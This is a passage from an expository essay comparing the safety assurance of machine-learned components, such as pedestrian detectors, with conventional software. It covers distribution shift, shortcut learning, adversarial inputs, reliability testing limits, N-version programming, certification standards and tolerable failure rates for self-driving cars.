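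The failure of Ariane 5 Flight 501 closely resembles distribution shift. The component stayed the same but its inputs changed, and its good record on Ariane 4 did not prevent its failure on Ariane 5. According to the aerospace journalist Tim Furniss, it had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in treating that earlier use as validation for Ariane 5.

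The two cases are less alike in what engineers could have known beforehand. The rocket's engineers had the planned trajectory and the 16-bit limit on paper, so they could have calculated that the value would overflow. The Board also concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem. Nobody can calculate from a weather forecast which pedestrians a detector will miss, so its developers have to collect pictures taken in fog and test it on them. On the other hand, the rocket's software worked perfectly until one number crossed a limit and then stopped working entirely, whereas YOLOv4 still passed 69 of the 100 difficult runs.

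Learned and conventional components both fail when an assumption about their surroundings stops being true, so distribution shift is a difference of degree between them. The assumptions behind conventional software are usually easier to write down and check, if someone thinks to do so.

### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. The National Academies committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Suppose that 95% of the bears in a collection stand in snow and 95% of the dogs don't. The rule "snow means bear" would get 95% of the pictures right. It would do just as well on test pictures from the same collection, so the test score wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

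Ten years ago the evidence was mostly anecdotal. IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* described a Google network that could identify dumbbells only when an arm was attached. In the same article, Philip Koopman worried that a car trained around people in orange safety shirts might learn to recognise the shirts rather than the people wearing them.

Researchers now test for shortcuts by separating the cue from the right answer. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes synthetic pictures of four kinds of vehicle in four kinds of surroundings. The networks train on some of the 16 combinations and are tested on others. Most of the standard methods failed almost completely. This doesn't tell us how often shortcuts cause trouble in practice, because the researchers designed the test so that shortcuts would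 fail. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that follow instructions in words. Its "shortcut rate" is the share of test runs in which the robot attempts the task suggested by a visual cue instead of the one in the instruction, so it doesn't count runs in which the robot attempts the right task and fails.

A shortcut can also rely on real information, which makes it harder to condemn. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) discusses models that judge from satellite images whether a building is damaged. Neighbouring buildings are usually in similar condition, so looking at them helps on average. But it misleads the model about a single collapsed house in an intact street, which rescuers might particularly want to find.

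Programmers use stand-ins as well. Braking software might treat the car as stationary whenever its wheels aren't turning, which is wrong if they have locked on ice. But a programmer chose that rule, a reviewer can read it, and somebody can replace it. In a network it is hard even to say where the rule is. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran image classifiers on two versions of a picture, one with a cue and one without. At each layer of the network, they took the internal values from the version without the cue and copied them into the place that the cue occupied in the other version. They then calculated how much of the cue's effect had gone,

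$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

where $z(x)$ is the network's score for its original answer with the cue present, $z(x')$ is the score without it, and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement at layer $l$. For example, the score for "bear" might be 8 with snow and 5 without. If a replacement at an early layer brings it down to 5.3, then $W_l$ is 0.9 and most of the effect has gone. If a replacement at a late layer only brings it down to 7.7, then $W_l$ is 0.1.

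Wang and Lu found that the cue's influence first spreads beyond its original place in the picture and later becomes impossible to remove from there. Engineers therefore can't remove the snow rule at any single place, at least in the later layers. Preventing a shortcut may be easier. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) proposes that shortcuts form when a simple cue is highly reliable early in training. If this is right, developers who already suspect a cue could make it unreliable at that stage.

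Shortcut learning differs in kind from the failures of conventional software. Conventional programs often rely on bad proxies too, but somebody wrote those rules in code that others can read. When an image classifier learns to identify wolves by the snow in the background, nobody chose that rule, and nobody can find it by reading the network.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose so that a learned component gets it wrong. A simplified detector shows why tiny alterations can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each number $x_i$ in a picture by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is high. An attacker who may change each number by at most $\epsilon$ lowers it where the weight is positive and raises it where the weight is negative. The total then falls by

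$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255 (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each number by 8 can lower the total by about 246. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 4. Real networks are more complicated than a single weighted sum, but over such small changes they behave enough like one for attackers to calculate whether to raise or lower each number.

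RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under attack, with the same limit of 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary network classifies 94.8% of clean pictures correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The leading defended network scores 93.7% on clean pictures and 73.7% under attack. A well-known defence from 2018 scores 44.0% under attack, so researchers have made progress. But an April 2026 copy of the list has no entry newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network with the 73.7% score first. Some of the standstill may come from researchers moving on to other problems. With a hundred categories instead of ten, the best RobustBench score under attack is 42.7%.

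The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. Bunzel collected 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and compared their accuracy on unaltered pictures with that of undefended networks of the same or similar design. The table covers 166 of them and omits the other 20, which face attacks with a different kind of limit.

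| Pictures | Largest change | Networks | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points when only exact matches between designs are counted. A network's score also depends on the kind of alteration. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 points when ten defended networks are tested on several kinds.

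Conventional software has hostile inputs too, such as a file that is longer than the program allows for and overwrites part of its memory. A programmer can fix that flaw permanently by adding a length check. The stopping-distance formula has no such weakness, since shifting the speed reading by 1 km/h at 70 km/h changes the answer by less than a metre. On the undefended network, the attacks succeeded on essentially every picture that it had classified correctly. This differs in kind from the flaws in conventional software, because vulnerable inputs are almost everywhere and no repair removes them all.

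How much vulnerability to adversarial changes matters for safety depends on whether anybody wants to attack the system. The National Academies committee notes that stickers on real objects can fool vision systems, so an attacker doesn't need to be able to alter the camera's image. But fog and dirt act more like random changes to an image than like changes calculated to fool a detector, so a poor score under attack is weak evidence of how the detector copes with them.

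### Wrong answers without a warning

Yang and Wang call the 31 failures in their simulator silent because the detector stopped meeting its requirement without raising an error, and the rest of the car received output that looked ordinary. Their runtime monitor, a separate component that checks another during operation, detected 29 of the 31.

The monitor worked from the detector's own output, so most of these failures had left a trace there. In one run, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, low sun blinded the camera, and a plainly visible pedestrian disappeared from the output for 12 frames. Nothing in the original system checked for such patterns. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, so its output looked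 exactly like a correct answer.

The National Academies committee explains why a network may be unable to detect that an input is new. A network learns to represent only the aspects of a picture that help with its training task. For example, a network that learned to tell cars from pedestrians by shape alone might carry no information about surface texture. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones only in texture, that network would represent it the same way as a familiar object. Developers can train on more varied data, but they can't check before deployment whether the data varied in all the ways that will matter.

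Conventional software can fail just as silently. The braking software that received its speed in the wrong units would calculate wrong distances for years without an error message. An error message doesn't guarantee safety either. The software on flight 501 detected its problem, but the shutdown that followed destroyed the rocket. One measure in *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, is that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best estimate. A pedestrian detector always sends its best estimate, which is why its failures are silent.

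Learned components and conventional software differ here only in degree. Programmers can add checks for impossible values because they know what the values mean, and the height rule for pedestrians is a check of this kind on a detector's output. Such checks catch fewer of a detector's mistakes, because when it misses a pedestrian its output looks the same as for an empty road, which is too common for a check to reject.

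### Repairs that break something else

After the loss of flight 501, the Board recommended switching off the alignment software immediately after lift-off. This repair is local because the software served no purpose in flight, so stopping it couldn't take away anything the rocket needed. The engineers could also have protected the conversion by replacing any value above 32,767 with 32,767. A reviewer could have confirmed from the code that all other values would convert as before.

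Repairs to conventional software sometimes break things that worked, which programmers call a regression. Fear of regressions probably contributed to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket. The Inquiry Board presumed that the engineers had kept a useless function because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

A learned component is much harder to change locally than conventional software. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs, its developers add pictures of wheelchairs and retrain it, which adjusts parameters that also contribute to its answers about everyone else. Two of the ResNet-50 copies from the previous section disagreed on 25% of ordinary pictures. If they were right equally often, replacing one with the other could turn right answers into wrong ones on up to 12.5% of all the pictures and correct an equal number of wrong answers, leaving the average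 score the same. Those copies were trained separately. Developers who continue training from the existing parameters would normally see fewer changes, but they would still have to test for them.

Adversarial training provides direct evidence that fixing one weakness can reduce accuracy elsewhere. In Bunzel's comparison, the defended ImageNet networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean pictures than their undefended counterparts. This is a net figure, so the share of answers that went from right to wrong must be at least as large. The comparison only approximates a repair, because many of the defended networks were separate projects with their own training methods.

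Repairs can cause regressions in both kinds of component. Engineers can often show which inputs a repair to conventional software cannot affect, but after retraining a network they can only test it, and a test covers only the inputs it uses. The problem also recurs, because the committee wants developers of systems in open environments to keep collecting unfamiliar cases and retraining on them. Developers can sometimes avoid retraining by adding a conventional rule outside the network, which is a local change like the Ariane repair.

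### Hazards with and without errors

A learned component can contribute to an accident even when its output is correct. Smith and colleagues account for this in their classification of how learned components contribute to hazards. They classify each case by whether the output is accurate, meaning correct or optimal by the component's own standard, and whether the engineers could have expected that behaviour from what they saw before release.

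| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A lane-keeping system correctly locates old lane markings that no longer apply, and follows them | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is |
| Unexpected | An aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, normally a good move, where the rules require both aircraft to bank right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

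An incorrect output isn't necessarily dangerous, so Smith and colleagues use separate limits for accuracy, meeting the component's requirement, and safety. A distance estimate can be inaccurate but still meet the requirement, and one that meets the requirement can still bring the car too close to the next lane.

Which row a failure belongs in depends partly on what the engineers anticipate. The case of the dark clothes moves from unexpected to expected if someone thinks of it in advance. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the rows differ little in concept, but they recommend different responses. Engineers can prevent much of the expected kind with better training data and a training measure that penalises dangerous conditions. They have to rely more on detecting trouble during operation and recovering from it when the failure is unexpected.

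Smith and colleagues say that their categories also apply to other software whose behaviour is hard to specify in advance. Flight 501 belongs in the table as an unexpected output with an error. The cases in the left-hand column make it a problem to accept a component based on its measured failure rate, because a test of the lane-keeping system's vision could record a correct answer while the car drifted into the next lane.

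## What conventional safety engineering can and cannot guarantee

One argument for accepting learned components based on their failure rates is that conventional methods never gave full guarantees either. Much of the support for this claim comes from two papers published in 1993, when engineers were starting to trust software with aircraft and nuclear reactors.

The best-known reliability requirement is that civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this is less excessive than it sounds. If a critical system just met the requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But it is difficult to show that a particular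 piece of software is that reliable before anyone flies with it.

### Ten billion hours

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the other 1993 paper, calculated how long a test would have to run. The two NASA researchers took a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of a failure within ten hours is $1 - e^{-10\lambda}$. Setting this to $10^{-9}$ gives the mean time to failure:

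$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{10}{-\ln(1 - 10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10} \text{ hours}$$

Ten billion hours is about 1.14 million years. Testers can run several copies of a system at once, which divides the expected wait for the first failure by the number of copies. Ten copies would need about 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies would need about 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. One failure also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take longer.

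Computing is much cheaper now. A million simulated copies would accumulate ten billion hours in about 14 months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini review the debate since their first paper and accept that simulation has made very long tests feasible. But testers then have to trust both the simulator and the program that checks whether each output was right. A small mistake in either could hide the one failure in billions of hours that they are looking for.

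### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

Testers also have a record of the bugs they found and fixed. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this record and extrapolates it to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix. This seems to make most of the testing unnecessary.

Butler and Finelli tried it on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In the program called A1, the probability of failing on a single input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. They fitted the line

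$$\ln p_k = 0.236 - 1.415k$$

where $p_k$ is the failure probability that goes with bug number $k$. Each bug is therefore about a quarter as likely to show itself as the one before.

A flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours. To meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, it can fail on no more than about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ of its inputs. According to the fitted line, A1 would meet this limit once its programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure on only about one input in $10^{14}$, so at ten inputs a second testers should expect to wait 340,000 years to see it. For the other five programs, the expected wait ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even if the model is exactly right, as these calculations assume, programmers can't fix a bug that hasn't appeared yet.

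The problem is less severe for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. That doesn't help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testers tend to find frequently triggered faults early, leaving the rare ones. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once every 5,000 years.

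A fix can introduce a new fault, and the record of earlier failures puts no limit on how bad the new one might be. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the time it has run since then.

### A run without failures

The best result a test can produce is no failures at all. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what somebody with no prior opinion of a program should conclude after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another $t$ hours is

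$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. It has a 99% chance of lasting another ten hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. It would have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours only if it had already run for a billion without failing.

Testing can make someone who already trusts a program trust it more, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier belief, not the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. That person needs to have almost that much confidence in the program before testing starts.

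A good development method gives only limited support for such a belief. If all $n$ earlier products of a method turned out to be reliable enough, and we have no other information, the chance that the next one will be is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate is generous to the method, because it treats all the projects as alike and assumes that somebody knows how reliable the earlier products really were. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining this evidence with a failure-free test would raise confidence somewhat, but nowhere near enough for the strictest requirements.

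Their argument is about what engineers can demonstrate, not what they can achieve. A program may already be good enough for an airliner, but nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Duplicating hardware makes it far more reliable, as with the two radars in the opening section, provided that the copies fail independently. N-version programming applies the same idea to software: several teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. If three versions each failed on one input in a million, independently, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers would only have to demonstrate the one-in-a-million rate for each version.

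Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, most of them close to graduating or already graduates, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

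The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If their failures were independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, given their individual failure rates. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

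Some of the shared mistakes were simple misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at both universities made shared mistakes, so having the same teachers can't fully explain them.

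Programs can fail together even if their programmers share no misconceptions, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. In fact they would both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000.

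Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics objected that the problem was too small to allow much variety, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own study of six versions, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

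Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had never tested whether its programs failed independently. They also argued that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The evidence they present supports their side of the dispute. In a NASA-led experiment, four universities wrote 20 programs with a method close to UCLA's, and the researchers, who included one of Knight and Leveson's critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

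Extra versions are still useful. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000, though another analysis of the same data found a smaller improvement, of five to nine times. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million. The experiment covered only one small program, and its researchers were careful not to generalise from it.

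Experiments can't show that versions of the most reliable software fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with coincident failures once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no coincident failures. Testers who took this as evidence of independence would claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

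Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that large language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. Versions written by one model might well contain the same mistakes, so the experimenters would need to measure how often the versions fail together.

### Certification by rigour

Since nobody can measure such low failure rates before release, regulators and standards bodies mostly rely on how rigorously developers worked. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets a software level according to how serious the consequences of a failure would be, and the level determines how much checking the developers must do. It explicitly assigns no failure rate to any level because the available prediction methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in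 *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

IEC 61508 is less consistent, because it attaches a failure probability to every SIL but asks software developers for good practice rather than a measured failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, knew of very few projects that had shown their software met the failure probability for its SIL, although they thought this should be routine.

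In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described aviation practice as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it has been achieved, certifying by some other, insufficient method. They later acknowledged that some readers called this a caricature. In 2011, they complained that there was still little hard evidence that the practices recommended in IEC 61508 improve the chances of success. Nobody was collecting figures, for example, on how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false. The people who depend on the standard had not agreed on what a developer may claim after following the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL).

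A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar view in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but considered the connection too weak to count as evidence that a product is dependable. When a factory makes identical parts, inspecting some of them reveals a lot about the rest, but software developers rarely build the same thing twice. The committee wanted developers to state exactly which properties they claim for a system and under what assumptions, and then to support those claims with tests and analysis of the system itself.

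Rigour doesn't establish a failure rate, but Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that it is evidence about how likely the software is to have no faults at all. Engineers use reviews and proofs to try to remove every fault, and a program without faults has a failure rate of zero rather than one in a billion. If assessors are justifiably 99% sure that a program is fault-free, the chance that it will ever fail because of a fault is at most 1%, however long it runs, whereas a program that fails on average once in 10,000 hours is almost certain to fail within 100,000. But the 99% figure doesn't show how often the program will fail if it does contain a fault.

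Daniels and Tudor are more hostile to failure rates for software. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They are right that the run would have been misleading, but their example counts against a test that omits an important condition, not against every use of statistics.

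Daniels and Tudor report that the European aviation regulator, EASA, won't accept rigour alone as protection against an error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. EASA has promoted dissimilar software as an additional safeguard, even though Knight and Leveson's results make the size of the benefit hard to predict. The American regulator disagreed, and the two were still trying to reconcile their positions in 2022.

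### Correct code for a harmful requirement

A mathematical proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, including inputs that no tester would try. Littlewood and Strigini mention two limits. The proof may contain a mistake, although they expected better techniques to reduce this problem. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

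The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people. The software did what Boeing's engineers had specified, so a proof that the code met its specification would have succeeded.

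The engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The National Research Council committee had warned about such assumptions twelve years before the second crash. It argued that if a system is safe only when people act in a certain way, those people are part of the system, and the safety evidence has to include an estimate of how likely they are to act that way. The committee also held that coding errors cause far fewer failures, and often less serious ones, than specifications that are missing or wrong for the circumstances. Boeing repaired MCAS by changing its requirements, so that it now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they indicate a steep angle.

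### The record of civil aviation

Conventional engineers can reply that their methods work, regardless of what anyone can prove in advance. Airliners have depended on software for decades, and the fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights (see the opening section). Littlewood, who did as much as anyone to show the limits of prediction, wrote in 2000 that the service records of recent civil aircraft had vindicated the safety claims made before they flew. He took this as evidence that competent engineers can judge such claims very well, but he also noted that equally competent engineers had lost the Ariane 5.

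Aviation's safety record is strong evidence that its whole approach works, but weaker evidence for the rigour of its software development. Airliners also have trained pilots, backup systems and investigators who study every serious accident, and nobody can easily tell how much each contributes. New designs also tend to be gradual changes to ones that have flown for years. A good record can also end suddenly. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

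The record of conventional software is encouraging for a learned component only if the component resembles that software. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can draw on experience with earlier products when the new one is very similar, but they point out that nobody has a good measure of similarity even between two conventional programs. A pedestrian detector trained on images differs far more from flight-control software than one flight-control program does from another.

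### Reading the code and keeping it simple

Whatever its record, conventional software has the further advantage that a reviewer can find a fault by reading the code, however rarely the fault matters. Testers find a fault only if the conditions that trigger it come up during the test, which is why the last bug in program A1 would take 340,000 years to appear. The mistake about 29 February would go undetected through nearly four years of testing, but a programmer who checked how the software handles dates could find it in an afternoon.

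Code review provides evidence that tests can't, although reviewers miss things and nobody can turn a clean review into a failure rate. A reviewer who shared the four students' belief about cosines, for example, would have approved their code. For the detector, this evidence is largely missing, because nobody can read a rule for recognising pedestrians in the network's parameters.

This evidence is stronger for simple programs. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where proofs already did. By 2011 they saw better tools and more experience with them. They also noted that critical systems range in size from air traffic control to nuclear protection systems that could in principle consist of a few lines of code. The stopping-distance calculation is nearer the small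 end, so an assessor could reasonably give it a high probability of being fault-free. Some safety designs back up a complex system with a very simple one for this reason.

Nobody could give a probability that SMIRK's pedestrian detector has no faults. Its requirement allowed it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians, so its developers expected mistakes from the beginning. Good practice can still improve the detector, but it can't support a claim that the detector is fault-free, so the developers have to base their safety argument on how often it fails.

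Butler and Finelli's arithmetic applies to that rate as well. Their derivation doesn't depend on whether programmers wrote the software or a training procedure produced it, so a learned component would also need 114,000 years of testing with ten copies. People who cite the paper to show that conventional methods guarantee nothing can't then rely on testing to demonstrate an equally low failure rate for a neural network. Both kinds of component lack a guarantee, but conventional software can have reviews, proofs and simplicity to support it as well as the same tests. Its lack of a guarantee is no reason to accept weaker evidence for the detector than for the software around it.

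Butler and Finelli saw two options, neither of which appealed to them. Engineers could give up measuring the reliability of critical software, or they could require less reliability from it. British nuclear inspectors chose the second. Their draft guidelines of 1991 did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so a plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate systems.

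The main protection system at the Sizewell B power station ran on about 100,000 lines of code, with a much simpler hard-wired system as backup. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. After extensive testing and analysis, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000. The engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough. Testers can directly check a failure rate of that size, for a learned component as well as for conventional software.

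## Setting a tolerable failure rate and testing against it

The Sizewell B engineers settled on a tolerable failure rate only after they knew what the evidence supported. Carmakers usually decide first how much risk is tolerable and then look for evidence that the car stays within it.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines terms for the tolerable risk and for the evidence that a system meets it. The standard covers systems that work as their engineers built them but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog, while its companion ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. An acceptance criterion is the highest level of risk at which a carmaker may release the system. A validation target is the measurable amount of evidence the carmaker uses to argue that it has met the criterion. For the braking system, the criterion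 might be at most one missed pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving, and the target might be 30,000 dangerous encounters in a row without a miss.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the criterion as a probability:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap G} P(i)}{\sum_{i \in A} P(i)} \ge AC$$

Here $P(i)$ is the operational profile, $A$ contains the inputs that satisfy the assumptions about the operating domain, $G$ contains those that the component handles safely, and $AC$ is the smallest acceptable share of safe responses. Nobody knows $P$ completely for an open road. Burton concludes that any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use, and that the lower the permitted rate, the more exact the estimate must be. He therefore wants developers to combine measured rates with other evidence, such as an analysis of what causes the component's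 errors.

### Choosing the criterion

British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means engineers must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a second camera in each of 100,000 cars would prevent two deaths over the cars' lifetime, and assessors value preventing a death at £2 million. At £50 per camera, the carmaker would pay £5 million for a benefit of £4 million. That isn't grossly disproportionate, so it should fit the cameras. At £500 each, it could probably leave them out. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) adds outer limits. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is generally intolerable for a member of the public, and below 1 in a million no further action is usually required. The rule gets stricter as technology gets cheaper, but between those limits it doesn't provide a number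 to test against.

French railway engineers have a simpler rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Where the old system's failures were recorded, its failure rate becomes the highest tolerable rate for the new one, even if that rate was unsatisfactory.

A self-driving car replaces a human driver, so its safety can be judged against human driving. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving recommended that regulators license such cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a standard it called a positive balance of risks. This rule allows some kinds of accident to become more common if others fall by more. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), makes a similar comparison in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles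 crash less often*, where he complains that the public has expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

The human record is not a demanding standard, though, because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make driverless cars safe. A sober driver watching the road would be a better standard. The robotaxi company Waymo has compared its software with a model of such a driver in collision-avoidance studies, but it can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

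Calculation can't settle which rule to use. The National Academies committee wants engineers, companies, regulators and the public to decide together, because tolerating too much risk leads to deaths and tolerating too little can block useful inventions.

### A good average and the people it leaves out

Suppose human drivers in some city kill 90 adults and 10 children a year, and self-driving cars would kill 40 adults and 20 children. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, so the cars would pass any test based on the average, but twice as many children would die. Their families could fairly object that the lives saved were other people's, and the objection is stronger if the developers could have prevented those deaths by collecting more pictures of children.

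The usual reply is that keeping human drivers would mean 40 more deaths a year, and that human errors also harm some people more than others. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

That reply is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't justify using the average as the only criterion. A regulator can set a ceiling for each group as well as for the total, and still require any further reduction that is reasonably practicable, which covers the missing pictures. Burton lists an equal distribution of errors across kinds of input as one requirement developers might set. A ceiling seems better than equality here, because a developer could equalise a detector's errors by making it miss more adults. Neither rule protects a group that nobody thought to list, and each extra ceiling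 needs its own evidence.

### The length of a test without failures

Suppose a component fails on a share $p$ of the occasions when somebody needs it, independently each time. It gets through $n$ occasions without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want confidence $C$ choose $n$ so that a component exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of only $1 - C$. Solving for $n$ gives

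$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's probability of failure per demand is no more than $p$ takes $n = \ln(0.05)/\ln(1-p)$ demands without a failure. The numerator is about −3 and, for small $p$, the denominator is close to $-p$, so $n$ is about $3/p$. Showing that Sizewell meets its figure of one failure in 1,000 demands would take about 3,000 demands without a failure.

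The 95% means that a component worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It isn't the probability that the component is good enough. Even a component that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails at a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. Testers can allow one failure if they lengthen the test to about $4.7/p$, or two if they lengthen it to about $6.3/p$. They have to decide how many to allow before they start, because a team that restarts the count after every failure will eventually pass.

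Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), counting each mile as a chance to fail. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive $3/p$, or 275 million miles, without a death. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If the cars did kill people, but at 80% of the human rate, they would have to drive about five billion miles to show that they were safer than human drivers.

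These distances are large, but not effectively infinite like Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours. At an average of 30 mph, human driving results in one death about every three million hours, roughly 300 times the rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours that aviation permits.

### Thirty thousand encounters

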